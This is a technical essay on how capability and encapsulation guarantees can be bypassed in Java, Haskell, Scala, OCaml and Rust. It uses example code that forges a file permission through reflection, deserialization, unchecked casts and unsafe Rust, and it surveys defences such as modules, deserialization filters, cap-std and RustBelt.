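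Java does not yet enforce the rule by default. According to Oracle's *Restricted Methods*, JDK 24 and later allow unapproved native access and print at most one warning per module. Anyone who wants to keep native code out of a Java program has to set `--illegal-native-access=deny`, which throws an exception instead. In May, Inside Java's *Quality Outreach Heads-up* (2026) still described errors by default as a future change. The feature lists for JDK 27 and, as of August, JDK 28 in InfoQ's *JDK 27 and JDK 28* (2026) do not include it.

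Some developers objected to the proposal on OpenJDK's mailing list. CC (2023), a Java developer, called it a first step towards a future they "would not want to live in", and asked what would happen to reflection and other features that can also break Java's guarantees. Another developer feared that JNI was being deprecated in practice. Buckley (2023), of Oracle, replied that there was no plan to remove JNI and that it would be "disabled by default, enabled by the user".

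OpenJDK has since extended the policy to reflection. JDK 26 warns when code uses reflection to change a final field, which a program should assign only once. OpenJDK notes that C code can still change the final fields of objects once a developer has enabled native access. Developers enable that access per module, but the native code can reach the whole process.

In the Pony language, a program receives one root capability when it starts and derives its other capabilities from that one. C code can open a file without holding any of them, so a package that can call C can bypass the whole system. Pony's compiler has a `--safe` option that takes a list of packages and rejects foreign calls in all others.

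Flix runs on the JVM, so its foreign functions are Java methods. A Flix project can assign a trust level to each dependency, and the restricted levels forbid both calls to Java and `unchecked_cast`. A programmer can therefore use an untrusted library for calculations without letting it bypass the effect types. In both languages, the protection depends on trusting the right packages, because the compiler does not inspect the foreign code that trusted packages call.

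### Languages without foreign calls in application code

Elm, a language for web pages, gives application authors less of this choice. It compiles to JavaScript, and some early users wrote "native modules", which let Elm code call JavaScript functions directly. Since version 0.19, released in 2018, the compiler has accepted these modules only in packages from Elm's own organisations.

Other Elm authors must use ports, which exchange messages with JavaScript. Elm checks the type of incoming data, so it rejects text where it expects a number. A pure function cannot get a value from a port while it runs, because the reply arrives later as a separate message. JavaScript behind a port can still do anything the web page may do, but Elm code cannot call it as if it were a pure function.

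Users who had relied on native modules objected to losing them. Some could not move working applications to the new version without rewriting parts of them. Ports were awkward for small calculations that the browser already offered, such as formatting a date for a particular country, because a simple function call became an exchange of messages. Critics also thought it unfair that the maintainers still allowed native modules in their own packages but not in anyone else's, which left users waiting for the maintainers to support each browser feature.

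The maintainers replied that native modules had never been an official feature, and that JavaScript inside packages would undermine Elm's promise that programs do not crash at runtime. They also wanted packages written only in Elm so that the compiler could safely remove unused functions and Elm might one day compile to something other than JavaScript.

If any package could contain JavaScript, users would have to trust whoever wrote each package they installed. With the restriction, they have to trust only one small group, but it disadvantages anyone whose needs that group has not met. Java and Pony let the application's developer decide, so the developer can make an exception for one library without waiting for the language's maintainers.

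In Roc, a functional language, only platforms can declare foreign functions; application code cannot. Each Roc application runs on a platform, which consists of a Roc interface and an implementation in a language such as Rust or Zig. The platform supplies every operation that affects the outside world. A platform for untrusted plugins could offer only two checked file operations, much like the `PluginAPI` module in Haskell. Unlike Elm's users, Roc programmers can write a new platform if the existing ones lack something, but whoever runs the application must then trust that platform's native code.

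### Isolating the foreign library

A program can also call C code without giving it the powers of the whole process. One way is to compile the C library to WebAssembly, an instruction format. A WebAssembly module can access only the memory its host assigns to it and call only the functions the host supplies. If the host supplies no file operations, the library cannot open a file, whatever its source code contains.

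The Firefox browser isolates several of its C and C++ libraries this way, using a framework called RLBox. A library confined to its own memory can still cause harm if the main program uses its results without checking them. A damaged library could return a false array length, for example, and make the main program read outside its own array. RLBox therefore marks the library's results as "tainted", and the C++ compiler rejects code that uses a tainted value without first checking it.

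Rust needs further checks because its types guarantee more. For instance, a Rust `bool` must be stored as 0 or 1, and treating any other byte as a `bool` is undefined behaviour, even if the C code never touched Rust's memory. *Building Bridges* (Schuermann, Toubes and colleagues, 2025) introduced Omniglot, a framework that aims to keep Rust sound when it calls untrusted, unmodified foreign libraries. According to Princeton University's *New tool protects updated code from legacy vulnerabilities*, Omniglot isolates the memory that C libraries use and checks shared memory for inconsistencies.

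These checks take time whenever data crosses the boundary. Amit Levy, one of Omniglot's developers, told Princeton that checking can make an application too slow to be useful, and that much of what was new in Omniglot was making the checks efficient. Schuermann and colleagues measured Omniglot's performance and found it about as good as that of approaches with weaker guarantees, and significantly better than that of approaches with similar guarantees.

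Isolating foreign code protects memory and files, but it does not make an incorrect pure type correct. A version of `rand` compiled to WebAssembly can still keep its hidden variable in its own memory and return a different number on each call. If a Haskell program imported this function as pure, the program's results could change when GHC optimised the code.

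## Reflection and serialization: getting past private constructors

In high-level languages, reflection and serialization let an attacker reach private data without supplying native code. Reflection lets a running program look up its own classes, fields and methods by name and use them. Serialization turns objects into bytes, and deserialization turns the bytes back into objects. Test tools, web frameworks and JSON libraries use these features routinely, but an attacker can use either one to forge a capability.

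### A permission that only trusted code may create

The Java class below represents permission to read one file. It is unrelated to Java's built-in class of the same name.

```java
package files;

public final class FilePermission implements Serializable {
    private final String path;

    private FilePermission(String path) {
        if (!path.startsWith("data/") || path.contains(".."))
            throw new SecurityException(path);
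        this.path = path;
    }

    static FilePermission grant(String path) {
        return new FilePermission(path);
    }

    public String read() throws IOException {
        return Files.readString(Path.of(path));
    }
}
```

Code that holds a `FilePermission` can call `read` to get the file's text. Only the class itself can call the private constructor, and only the trusted package `files` can call `grant`, so that package controls which code can read which files. The constructor also refuses any path outside the `data` folder.

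Suppose the application gives a plugin a permission for `data/notes.txt`, and the plugin, as in Joe-E, has no other way to open files. It should then be unable to read `data/payroll.txt`, which the constructor would accept but nobody has granted, or `accounts.db`, which is outside the folder.

### Forging the permission with reflection

In ordinary Java, the plugin can get the payroll file by calling the private constructor:

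```java
var make = FilePermission.class.getDeclaredConstructor(String.class);
make.setAccessible(true);
FilePermission forged = make.newInstance("data/payroll.txt");
```

The first line finds the constructor that takes a string. `setAccessible(true)` turns off the check that blocks access to private members, and `newInstance` calls the constructor. The constructor's code still runs, so the plugin could not get `accounts.db` this way.

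To get that file, the plugin can change the permission it already holds:

```java
var field = FilePermission.class.getDeclaredField("path");
field.setAccessible(true);
field.set(permission, "accounts.db");
permission.read();
```

No constructor runs here, so nothing checks the new path. The field is `final`, but reflection can still change it. If other code shares the permission object, its next call to `read` will return the accounts too.

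Oracle (2023) lists three other features that can break encapsulation in the same way: native code, the internal class `sun.misc.Unsafe`, and agents, which can rewrite the methods of a class after Java has loaded it. For example, an agent could remove the folder check from the constructor. Oracle adds that any library can use these features, even one that the application includes only because another library needs it.

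Reflection can break a class's guarantees even when the library using it isn't malicious. Pressler, Buckley and Reinhold's draft policy for Java, *Integrity by Default*, describes a counter class whose value should always be even because its public methods only add or subtract two. If a JSON library sets the counter's private field by reflection, as many such libraries do, an odd number in the JSON text produces an odd counter. A library that loaded `FilePermission` objects this way would let anyone who could edit the text choose which path a permission covers.

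### How Java is restricting reflection

JDK 9 added modules, which group packages. When a module exports a package, outside code can use the package's public classes, but it can't access private members through reflection unless the module also opens the package. If `FilePermission` is in a package that is exported but not opened, and the plugin is outside the module, `setAccessible` throws an exception and both forgeries fail.

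This works only if the application loads the package as a module. Java puts everything on the class path into a single unnamed module, where reflection can still reach private members. The developer can also open a package with the `--add-opens` option.

Java's own internal classes were harder to close because many libraries relied on them. *JEP 396* (Buckley and Reinhold, 2020) closed most of them by default in JDK 16 but kept an option that reopened them all. The next proposal, announced in Inside Java's *New candidate JEP* (2021), removed that option. Both proposals left `sun.misc.Unsafe` available.

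These changes are part of the policy that Pressler, Buckley and Reinhold call integrity by default. As with native code, only the application's developer may give up a guarantee, because that developer is the one accountable to the users.

Heidinga (2023), an engineer at Red Hat, objected to an earlier version of the draft, which compared code without strong encapsulation to "a castle in the sand". He found the comparison hard to reconcile with Java's almost 30 years of success. He also read the draft in light of the plan to remove the Security Manager, which could deny reflection to untrusted code. JDK 24 has since permanently disabled the Security Manager.

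Many large applications need options such as `--add-opens` to run, and a developer who copies one from a library's installation guide may not have thought about what it permits. A reviewer can still see from the options which protections the application has given up, and the options give library authors a reason to stop requiring them.

### Final fields in JDK 26

*JEP 500*, the proposal behind JDK 26's warnings about final fields, addresses the second forgery. Pressler and Buckley write that Java has let reflection change final fields since JDK 5, so that independent serialization libraries could fill them as Java's own serialization does. They now call this a poor choice. Letting final fields change also slows programs, because the JVM cannot compute an expression once and reuse the result if a field in it might change.

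The new rules add two conditions for changing a final field by reflection. The field's package must be open to the module making the change, and the application's developer must have enabled such changes for that module with `--enable-final-field-mutation`. JDK 26 does not yet enforce these conditions by default. It prints at most one warning per module and allows the change, so the plugin's attack still works on the class path. A developer can block it now with `--illegal-final-field-mutation=deny`, which will become the default in a later release. The proposal is the first of three on the subject, according to Buckley's slides of February 2026.

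Even when Java enforces the rules, they will not cover everything:

- They apply only to final fields. If the author of `FilePermission` had left out the word `final`, only the module boundary would protect `path`.
- They do not stop reflection from calling a private constructor, which again depends on the module boundary.
- They exempt deserialization. A special interface, `sun.reflect.ReflectionFactory`, will still let libraries fill the final fields of classes that implement `Serializable`, as `FilePermission` does.

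Pressler, Buckley and Reinhold also limit what the policy covers. A Java program that can write to the right folder could alter a compiled class on disk before Java loads it, and they leave it to the operating system to prevent this.

### Mirrors: reflection as a capability

Java decides whether to allow reflection by checking which module the calling code belongs to. A capability language could instead require the code to hold an object that performs reflection.

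*Mirrors* (Bracha and Ungar, 2004) proposed a design that makes this possible. In Java, every object has a `getClass` method that leads to the reflection system, so a program that gives out an object also gives out a starting point for reflection. Bracha and Ungar moved such methods from ordinary objects into separate objects called mirrors. To inspect a car, a program first gets a mirror of the car from a mirror factory, then gets the car's class from the mirror.

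The main aim of mirrors was to make reflection easier to replace or leave out. A tool for browsing classes could use one kind of mirror for its own program and another for a program on a remote machine. Java's debugging interface already worked this way. A small device could omit the mirrors.

Separating reflection from ordinary objects does not restrict who can use it. In the paper's sketch, the factory is a public static method, so any code can call it. For security, the factory has to be a capability that the application passes only to code it trusts. The application could then give a debugger full access and give the plugin either nothing or a mirror that shows only public members.

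A full-power mirror would be among the most dangerous capabilities in the program. Code that held one could start from any object it had, follow private fields from one object to the next, and take any file or network capabilities it found.

Even without capabilities, mirrors make reflection easier to detect. *Design Principles for Metaprogramming* praises Dart, whose programs must import a mirror library to use reflection. The import is fixed when the program compiles, so a reviewer or a checking tool can see it.

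### False type information and hidden names in Haskell

Haskell's equivalent of a private constructor is one that its module does not export, such as `UnsafeRIO` in the plugin example. Two of the four attacks that Terei and colleagues list resemble reflection.

The first attack uses `Typeable`, a class of types that carry a description of themselves at run time. The library function `cast` compares the descriptions of two types. If they match, it converts the value with an unchecked cast, and otherwise it returns nothing. This is safe as long as every description is true. In 2012, however, programmers could write the descriptions themselves, and a plugin could define one for `RIO` that copied `IO`'s:

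```haskell
instance Typeable1 RIO where
    typeOf1 _ = typeOf1 (return () :: IO ())

runMe :: RIO ()
runMe = fromJust (cast (writeFile "accounts.db" ""))
```

The `1` in these names marks types that take one parameter, as `RIO` and `IO` do. When `cast` compares `IO ()` with `RIO ()`, it finds identical descriptions and makes the conversion. The application then runs a file operation that `pathOK` never checked. Terei and colleagues explain that the original designers of `Typeable` had expected the compiler to generate the descriptions, which would have prevented the attack. GHC now generates them for every type and rejects handwritten ones.

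The second attack uses Template Haskell, the feature that generates code during compilation. Its `reify` function looks up a type's definition, including constructors that the module does not export:

```haskell
runMe = $(do
    TyConI (NewtypeD _ _ _ _ (NormalC wrap _) _) <- reify ''RIO
    [| $(conE wrap) (writeFile "accounts.db" "") |])
```

The second line finds the hidden constructor and binds it to `wrap`. The third line generates an expression that applies it to the forbidden action. GHC accepts the expression because it restricts hidden names only when a programmer types them into the source file, and this one came from `reify`. `reify` resembles `getDeclaredConstructor`, except that the attack happens at compile time.

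### Casts that make a type forget a capability

`Typeable` had false information to compare. A Scala cast that removes a capability from a type has no information to compare at all.

Take the function from Odersky and colleagues' example, which reads a secret file through the temporary capability `fs`. If it returns a string, its type is `() ->{fs} String`. A programmer can write:

```scala
val harmless = readSecret.asInstanceOf[() -> String]
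```

Scala checks some casts at runtime. According to documentation quoted in *@uncheckedVariance soundness*, a discussion among Scala users, casting the number 1 to a string throws an exception. Casting a list of numbers to a list of strings does not, because the compiler erases the element type and the runtime can check only that the value is a list.

The compiler erases capabilities too. At run time, `() ->{fs} String` and `() -> String` are both functions without arguments, so the cast succeeds. The function can still read the file through `fs`, but the compiler now lets it leave the block.

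A forgotten capability causes no exception because the function works as its author intended, whereas a bad cast between ordinary types often causes one later, when the program uses a number as a string.

Reflection can also discard the capability information in a type. A method called through Java's reflection returns a plain `Object`, whose type has no list of capabilities. Scala's safe mode for code written by agents therefore bans reflection as well as unchecked casts.

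Scala's `@uncheckedVariance` annotation can act as a cast, but a reviewer who searches a program for `asInstanceOf` would miss it. The annotation turns off the check on variance rules, which determine, for example, whether a list of cats counts as a list of animals. In a discussion thread about the annotation, one participant called it "basically `asInstanceOf`". The user who started the thread showed that it can produce three types where the first is a subtype of the second and the second of the third, but the first is not a subtype of the third. He also complained that the documentation did not explain when the annotation was safe.

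### What Java does when it deserializes an object

Deserialization can forge a `FilePermission` without `setAccessible`. Java's class for this is `ObjectInputStream`, and its `readObject` method works roughly as follows:

1. It reads the name of a class from the bytes, along with the names and types of the class's fields.
2. It finds and loads the class with that name. The bytes choose the class, which can be any serializable class available to the program.
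3. It checks that the class implements `Serializable` and that its version number matches the one in the bytes.
4. It allocates a new object without running the class's constructor. Java runs only the constructor of the nearest parent class that is not serializable. For `FilePermission` this is `Object`, whose constructor does nothing.
5. It copies values from the bytes into the fields, including private and final ones.
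6. If the class defines a special method, also called `readObject`, Java runs it and lets it control how the fields are filled.
7. It returns the finished object with the type `Object`, and the program casts it to the type it expected.

To attack this process, the plugin can serialize its own permission for `data/notes.txt`. The bytes store the path's length, 14, followed by its text. The plugin changes the length to 11 and the text to `accounts.db`, then deserializes the result. Java builds a `FilePermission` for the accounts file without calling the constructor, so the folder check inside it never runs.

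A closed module does not protect the class from serialization. OpenJDK's *Towards Better Serialization* explains that Java's serialization ignores the limits on private members and bypasses constructors, giving each serializable class "an invisible but public constructor". It also notes that subclasses inherit serializability, so an author can create a serializable class without noticing. The simplest defence for a capability like `FilePermission` is not to make it serializable.

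### Why repeating the check is not enough

The usual advice is to repeat the constructor's checks in the special `readObject` method. The *Java Object Serialization Specification* recommends assuming that an adversary wrote the bytes. It adds that only the class can do the checking, since the serialization system does not know which values the class allows. For `FilePermission`, the check would look like this:

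```java
private void readObject(ObjectInputStream in)
        throws IOException, ClassNotFoundException {
    in.defaultReadObject();
    if (!path.startsWith("data/") || path.contains(".."))
        throw new InvalidObjectException(path);
}
```

This keeps the plugin away from `accounts.db`, but the plugin can still forge a permission for `data/payroll.txt`. The path is valid, and the bytes don't record whether the trusted package ever granted the permission. Checking the data can enforce a rule such as "the counter is even", but whether a capability is legitimate depends on how its holder obtained it. Jim Graham (1996), an engineer at Sun, raised a similar problem in a mailing-list discussion of Java serialization, writing that some objects are secure only because their state "was set up inside a secure environment".

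Deserialized copies cause trouble even if nobody edits the bytes. The SEI's coding standard gives the example of malicious code that uses deserialization to make a second instance of a class that should have only one. Suppose `FilePermission` had a field that let the application revoke a permission. The plugin could serialize its permission while it was valid, wait for the application to revoke it, and then restore the old copy.

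The bytes can also contain several references to one object. OpenJDK warns that when a class creates a private object in its constructor, other code may hold a reference to that object after deserialization. If `FilePermission` kept its path in a mutable object, an attacker could hold a second reference and change the path after the check had passed.

One remedy is for the trusted package to keep a list of the permission objects it has created and refuse any object not on the list. A deserialized copy would fail this test because it is a new object, even if its contents are the same. The list would not stop reflection from changing the path inside a genuine permission. *The Heart of Spritely*, the Spritely Institute's guide to programming with capabilities, describes a similar check. In its example, a blog accepts a post only if the post supplies a proof that the blog's own code sealed when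 it created the post. The blog opens the proof and checks that it refers to that same post, not just to one with equal contents.

### Bytes that make a program run code

So far the attacker has been a plugin that runs its own code. Deserialization also lets an attacker who can only send data do harm, because the data determines which classes Java loads and therefore which special methods it runs. The attacker can look for serializable classes in the program's libraries whose methods call one another in a useful order. This sequence of calls is known as a gadget chain, and it can end by running a command on the server.

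The program casts the object to the expected type only after the methods have run, so the cast cannot stop them. Scala's *Deserialization Security and Gadget Chains* therefore warns that no validation after deserialization can make `ObjectInputStream` safe for untrusted data. It recommends using a format such as JSON with a library that does not create objects of arbitrary classes.

Replacing Java's serialization with another library does not necessarily remove the problem. According to DZone, Kryo, a popular alternative, builds an object by finding a constructor without arguments, making it accessible if it is private, calling it, and filling in the fields. An attacker could name any class with such a constructor, even one not marked as serializable. Kryo would not build a `FilePermission`, whose only constructor takes a path, but it could if the class's author added an empty private constructor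 for convenience.

Reviewers also have trouble finding these attacks with automated tools. *Seneca* (2023), which maps the methods a Java program may call during deserialization, notes that deserialization relies on reflection, which is hard for tools to analyse without running the program.

### OCaml's Marshal and Rust's derived deserializers

OCaml's `Marshal` library does not store type names in the bytes. Its reading function has the type `string -> int -> 'a`, where the string contains the bytes, the integer says where to start, and `'a` is whatever type the caller wants. If a module `File_permission` hides the fact that its type `t` is really a string, a plugin can still write:

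```ocaml
let forged : File_permission.t =
  Marshal.from_string (Marshal.to_string "accounts.db" []) 0
```

The inner call turns the text into bytes, and the outer call reads them back as a permission. OCaml does not check that the bytes represent a permission, so this is a universal cast, like the one that `unsafePerformIO` makes possible in Haskell. If the text does not match the permission's hidden representation, the program may crash.

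Rust has no built-in serialization. Most programs use a library called serde, which can generate a deserializer from a one-line annotation:

```rust
#[derive(Deserialize)]
pub struct FilePermission { path: String }
```

The field `path` is private, but the generated code becomes part of the module that defines the type, so it can set the field. Any code that can use the type can call this generated code. A plugin can therefore pass `{"path":"accounts.db"}` to serde's JSON reader and receive a permission. Neither the plugin nor the generated code needs an `unsafe` block.

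The forged value in Rust is a well-formed `FilePermission`, so forging it breaks encapsulation but not memory safety. The type's author also has more control than in OCaml, because an outsider cannot add the annotation to someone else's type, and the author can configure serde to build the value through a function that checks the path. As in Java, that function can reject a bad path but cannot check whether anyone granted access to a valid one.

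### Java's filters and records

Java now offers two defences that don't replace its existing serialization. One is a deserialization filter, which inspects each class named in the bytes before Java creates the object and can reject any class that isn't on the developer's approved list. According to InfoQ, the filter was meant for Java 9, but its developers also added it to versions 6, 7 and 8. InfoQ says it can help prevent attacks like an earlier one that affected Apache Commons, a widely used set of libraries.

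A filter that rejects `FilePermission` stops attackers from forging permissions through the application's own input. But filters check classes and the size of the data, not the contents of fields. If the application needs to load saved permissions, the filter has to accept `FilePermission`, and it will also accept one with an edited path.

JDK 16 added records, a compact kind of class. Java deserializes a record by calling its main constructor, so the constructor's checks always run. Reflection also cannot change a record's fields.

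However, records suit data better than capabilities. Java requires a record's main constructor to be at least as accessible as the record itself, so a public `FilePermission` record would have a public constructor, and the plugin could write `new FilePermission("data/payroll.txt")`. An author can avoid this by hiding the record behind a public interface, but someone who edits the serialized bytes could still create a permission for any file in the folder.

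OpenJDK's document proposes applying the same principle to ordinary classes. Programmers would write explicit methods for taking objects apart and rebuilding them, and deserialization would use normal constructors or factory methods. OpenJDK presents this as a direction to explore, not a plan for a particular release.

### Serialization between parties that distrust each other

Mark Miller designed a form of serialization for the capability language E so that neither the saved objects nor the code that restores them has to trust the other. Christine Lemmer-Webber, who based a system called Aurie on Miller's design, traces its central idea to a suggestion by Jonathan Rees that serialization can work as evaluation in reverse. Evaluation produces objects from expressions, so serialization can get from each object an expression that would produce it again.

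For a file permission, it would work like this:

1. The serializer asks the permission to describe itself. It cannot read private fields, so the permission decides what to reveal.
2. The permission answers with a call that would recreate it: call `grant` on the file granter, with the argument `data/notes.txt`.
3. The serializer writes down the call. It cannot store the granter itself, which is a live capability, so it writes a name for it.
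4. The program that restores the data decides which object, if any, that name stands for.
5. It makes the call, and `grant` checks the path as usual.

An attacker who edits the saved data can change the argument or write a different call. But the data contains only names, which give no access until the restoring program connects them to objects, so the program can limit the damage by choosing which objects to supply. An edited request for the payroll file will succeed if the program supplies a granter for the whole folder, but will fail if the granter can issue permissions only for the plugin's own files.

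Aurie is part of Goblins, a capability system from the Spritely Institute. According to the institute's manual, an object in Goblins can describe itself using only the capabilities it has, so a malicious object can't come back with more power than it had when the program saved it.

The design requires more work from programmers than Java's, because each kind of object needs a way to describe itself. Lemmer-Webber first built Aurie as a separate library and found it "very annoying to integrate". Many of Goblins' common object types did not support it, so programs could not save them. She then redesigned it as part of Goblins to encourage authors to write a description for every object worth saving.

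## Unsafe Rust: how a memory hatch becomes a capability hatch

In Rust, leaving out the annotation that generates a deserializer for `FilePermission` prevents forgery through serde, but code that uses the `unsafe` keyword can still forge the permission. The keyword lets programmers bypass some of Rust's memory rules. Because a capability is a value in memory, code that can write any memory can produce any capability.

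### What the keyword permits

Rust's *Unsafety*, a chapter of the language's reference manual, lists eight operations that safe code may not use:

| Operation | What the compiler cannot check |
|---|---|
| Reading or writing through a raw pointer | Whether the address holds a live value of the right type |
| Using a mutable global variable, or an unsafe one defined outside Rust | Whether another thread is changing it |
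| Reading a field of a union, a type whose fields share the same bytes | Which field the program last stored |
| Calling an unsafe function, such as most C functions | Whether the call meets the function's written conditions |
| Calling a function compiled for special processor features from one compiled without them | Whether the processor has those features |
| Implementing an unsafe trait, an interface with extra conditions | Whether the type meets them, for example by being safe to share between threads |
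| Declaring a block of foreign functions | Whether the declared types match the foreign code |
| Applying an unsafe attribute | Whether, for example, a name chosen for the linker is already in use |

The `unsafe` keyword switches off nothing else. According to the Rust Book's *Unsafe Rust*, the compiler still applies its usual borrowing rules to every reference inside an unsafe block. All Rust code must avoid undefined behaviour, but in unsafe code the programmer has to ensure that it does.

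### Safe Rust can delete files

Rust's types track who owns a piece of memory and who may change it. They do not track effects, so this function compiles without the keyword:

```rust
pub fn double(x: i32) -> i32 {
    let _ = std::fs::remove_file("accounts.db");
    x * 2
}
```

Rust's guide to unsafe code lists deleting the production database among the things that count as safe in Rust, along with deadlocks and memory leaks. Microsoft's *Safety Guidelines* for Rust give a similar example, a function called `delete_database()` that is dangerous but still safe in Rust's sense.

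Rust therefore has no effect types for `unsafe` to falsify. The keyword matters when a library adds capabilities to the language, because the library relies on private fields to stop other code from making them. A plugin in another module can forge a `FilePermission` like this:

```rust
let forged: FilePermission = unsafe {
    std::mem::transmute(String::from("accounts.db"))
};
```

`transmute` reinterprets the bytes of one value as a value of another type. The compiler checks only that the two types have the same size, which they do here because the permission contains only a string. Rust does not guarantee that the two types have the same layout, but with current compilers they do. The plugin now holds a working permission that no constructor checked. The call does not corrupt memory, so a tool that looks for undefined behaviour will not report it.

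### Forging a file from the number 7

Forging access to an open file is even simpler. On Unix systems such as Linux, the operating system keeps a table of each process's open files. A program refers to each file by its position in that table, a small integer called a file descriptor. Rust's `File` type is a wrapper around this integer.

Suppose the application has opened the accounts file and received descriptor 7. A plugin in the same process can write:

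```rust
let accounts = unsafe { File::from_raw_fd(7) };
```

The plugin can now read the accounts through `accounts` without naming the file or receiving it. It does not need to know the number either, because it can try 3, 4, 5 and so on until one works.

Forging a file descriptor need not damage memory, and Rust's designers had reserved `unsafe` for operations that could. For that reason, they had made even `mem::forget` safe, though it can leak resources. *I/O safety*, the proposal behind Rust's present rules, gave two arguments for treating descriptors as an exception. First, a program can map a file into memory and read it like an array, so a write through a forged descriptor could change memory that Rust assumes is constant. Second, if any code can use any descriptor, nobody can limit what a package might do without reading every other package in the program.

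Under the proposal, an I/O operation is valid only if the operating system explicitly returned the descriptor and still associates it with the same resource. This rules out a descriptor the program guessed, even correctly. It also rules out one whose file the program has closed, because the system may since have given the same number to another file.

`from_raw_fd` was already unsafe, but safe code could bypass it because many library functions accepted any value that could supply a raw descriptor, including a plain integer. For example, a caller could write `do_some_io(&7)` to use a library function called `do_some_io` on descriptor 7. The proposal introduced `OwnedFd`, which closes its file when the program discards it, and `BorrowedFd`, which the compiler does not let outlive the resource it refers to. A function that takes one of these types does not accept a plain integer.

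Adoption is gradual. Rust's *Module io*, in the standard library documentation, says that existing packages often use raw descriptors without marking the operation unsafe. A plugin that cannot use `unsafe` can still pass a descriptor number to any such package among its dependencies.

The documentation also describes a hole that Rust's developers do not intend to close. On Linux, a process can read and write its own memory through a special file, `/proc/self/mem`. Safe Rust can open this file like any other and overwrite a private field. Rust's developers treat the file as outside the program, like a debugger, and recommend a sandbox to anyone who needs to block it. Unrestricted access to files can therefore give safe code the power to write any of its process's memory.

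### cap-std's capabilities

The cap-std library offers versions of Rust's file and network functions that require a capability. *Crate cap_std* describes the two main types. A `Dir` represents an open folder, and a program opens files by their paths within it. A `Pool` represents a set of network addresses that its holder may contact.

Sunfishcode, in *Introducing cap-std, a capability-based version of the Rust standard library*, gives the example of a function that writes a greeting to a file in a temporary folder. If an attacker can choose the file name and includes enough `..` steps, the ordinary version might overwrite the user's login key. The cap-std version takes the folder as an argument:

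```rust
fn hello(name: &Path, tmp: &Dir) -> Result<()> {
    tmp.write(name, "hello world")
}
```

`write` returns an error if the path leads out of `tmp`, whether through `..` or a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another path). This holds even if another program renames folders at the same moment. On recent versions of Linux, cap-std has the operating system keep the lookup inside `tmp`. Elsewhere, it may have to open the parts of the path one at a time.

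cap-std's source code explains why a `Dir` is a capability: every function that exposes a raw descriptor is unsafe, so safe code cannot forge a handle. But the library cannot remove Rust's ordinary file functions, and cap-std's introduction warns that it "is not a sandbox for untrusted Rust code". An application that wanted to confine a plugin to one `Dir` would also have to forbid:

- unsafe code, which can forge a `Dir`;
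- the standard functions for opening files, using the network and starting programs;
- five methods of the standard `Path` type, including `read_dir` and `metadata`, which look like operations on names but consult the real file system;
- `ambient_authority()`, a cap-std function described below;
- packages that do any of these things on the plugin's behalf.

A program can get its first `Dir` by calling `Dir::open_ambient_dir`, which accepts any path. In cap-std's first version, this function was unsafe. Now it takes an argument of type `AmbientAuthority`, which any code can obtain by calling `ambient_authority()`. That call only marks the place so that reviewers can search for it. The change suits honest programmers, but banning the `unsafe` keyword no longer stops a hostile plugin from opening any folder this way.

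Bugs in cap-std can also let a path escape. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for cap-std in cargo* includes a low-severity advisory about Windows, where certain file names refer to devices no matter which folder they appear in. cap-std did not block every such name.

Wuyts described a plan, developed with sunfishcode, to build capabilities into Rust itself. A new kind of function could use only what its signature declares. They thought the design was plausible and compatible with existing programs, but they still had to show that enough people would benefit before formally proposing it.

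### Hiding an unsafe block behind a safe interface

Programmers are supposed to put unsafe code inside functions that any safe code can call without causing undefined behaviour. Rust's reference manual calls such unsafe code sound. In this example, `get_unchecked` reads a byte without checking that the position is inside the array:

```rust
pub struct Cursor { data: Vec<u8>, pos: usize }

impl Cursor {
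    pub fn current(&self) -> u8 {
        unsafe { *self.data.get_unchecked(self.pos) }
    }
    pub fn rewind(&mut self) { self.pos = 0; }
}
```

Suppose the only way to make a `Cursor` is a constructor that rejects empty arrays and sets `pos` to 0. Then `pos` is always a valid position, and `current` is sound. If someone adds a method that sets `pos` to any number the caller supplies, a caller can make `current` read outside the array, even though the new method contains no unsafe code.

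A reviewer therefore has to read more than the unsafe block. *A Trace-based Approach for Code Safety Analysis* (Xu, 2025) argues that judging one method of a type in isolation is wrong, because the methods jointly maintain the condition that the unsafe code needs. Because `pos` is private, the reviewer doesn't have to read beyond the module, as with the `Log` class.

### What RustBelt proved

*RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) gave the first machine-checked proof that this way of hiding unsafe code can work. The proof uses a simplified language close to the intermediate form that Rust's compiler translates programs into.

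The usual kind of soundness proof shows that a well-typed program stays well typed at every step. As *Modular Formal Verification of Rust Programs with Unsafe Blocks* (2022) explains, that method fails here because unsafe code does not follow safe Rust's typing rules in the first place. RustBelt's proof instead describes how values of each type must behave:

1. It gives each type a meaning, which states what memory a value of that type controls and what other code may do with it.
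2. It shows that code built according to safe Rust's typing rules always respects these meanings.
3. It shows that a program whose parts all respect the meanings has no undefined behaviour.
4. For a library with unsafe code, someone must prove separately that each public function respects the meaning of its type.

The meaning of `Cursor` would include the condition that `pos` is inside the array. The original `current` and `rewind` would pass the fourth step, but the colleague's method would fail it.

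Jung and colleagues carried out the fourth step for some of the most important Rust libraries. In doing so they found a bug, according to *RustBelt* (2017), a blog post about the project. In some cases, Rust wrongly let threads share the guard object that gives a thread access to locked data.

*Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) treats the result as grounds for later researchers to assume that safe Rust is memory-safe. For a given program, that assumption also depends on every unsafe library it uses, and most of those libraries have no such proof. The simplified language also leaves out unwinding, in which a program cleans up its unfinished function calls after a panic (Rust's response to an unrecoverable error), and real libraries have had bugs in how they handle it.

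### Bugs behind safe interfaces

In 2021, Yechan Bae and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built Rudra, a tool that searches Rust code for three unsound patterns. They scanned 43,000 packages in six and a half hours and found 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs. These led to 76 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Two of the bugs were in Rust's standard library.

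One of those two was in `String::retain`, which keeps the characters that pass a test supplied by the caller. It moved the kept characters forward to fill the gaps and corrected the string's length at the end. If the test panicked halfway, the length was never corrected. A program that caught the panic could then be left with a string that was not valid UTF-8, even if the caller had written no unsafe code, and other safe functions rely on strings being valid UTF-8.

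*Fearless Unsafe* (Cui, Mao and colleagues, 2024) examined all 419 Rust entries in CVE up to the end of January 2024. It traced 198 to misuse of unsafe code, and 86% of those to misuse of standard library functions. The documentation was partly at fault. In a group of functions the paper compared, the same mistake by the caller can make a program free the same memory twice, but only one type's documentation mentioned that danger explicitly.

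Programmers usually look for such mistakes with the interpreter Miri. McCormack and colleagues found that many of the developers they studied had tried Miri, but its slowness and missing features put most of them off using it again. Miri also checks only the executions that programmers run in it. Rust doesn't fully define what unsafe code may do, so Miri can apply either of two competing sets of pointer rules, neither of which is official.

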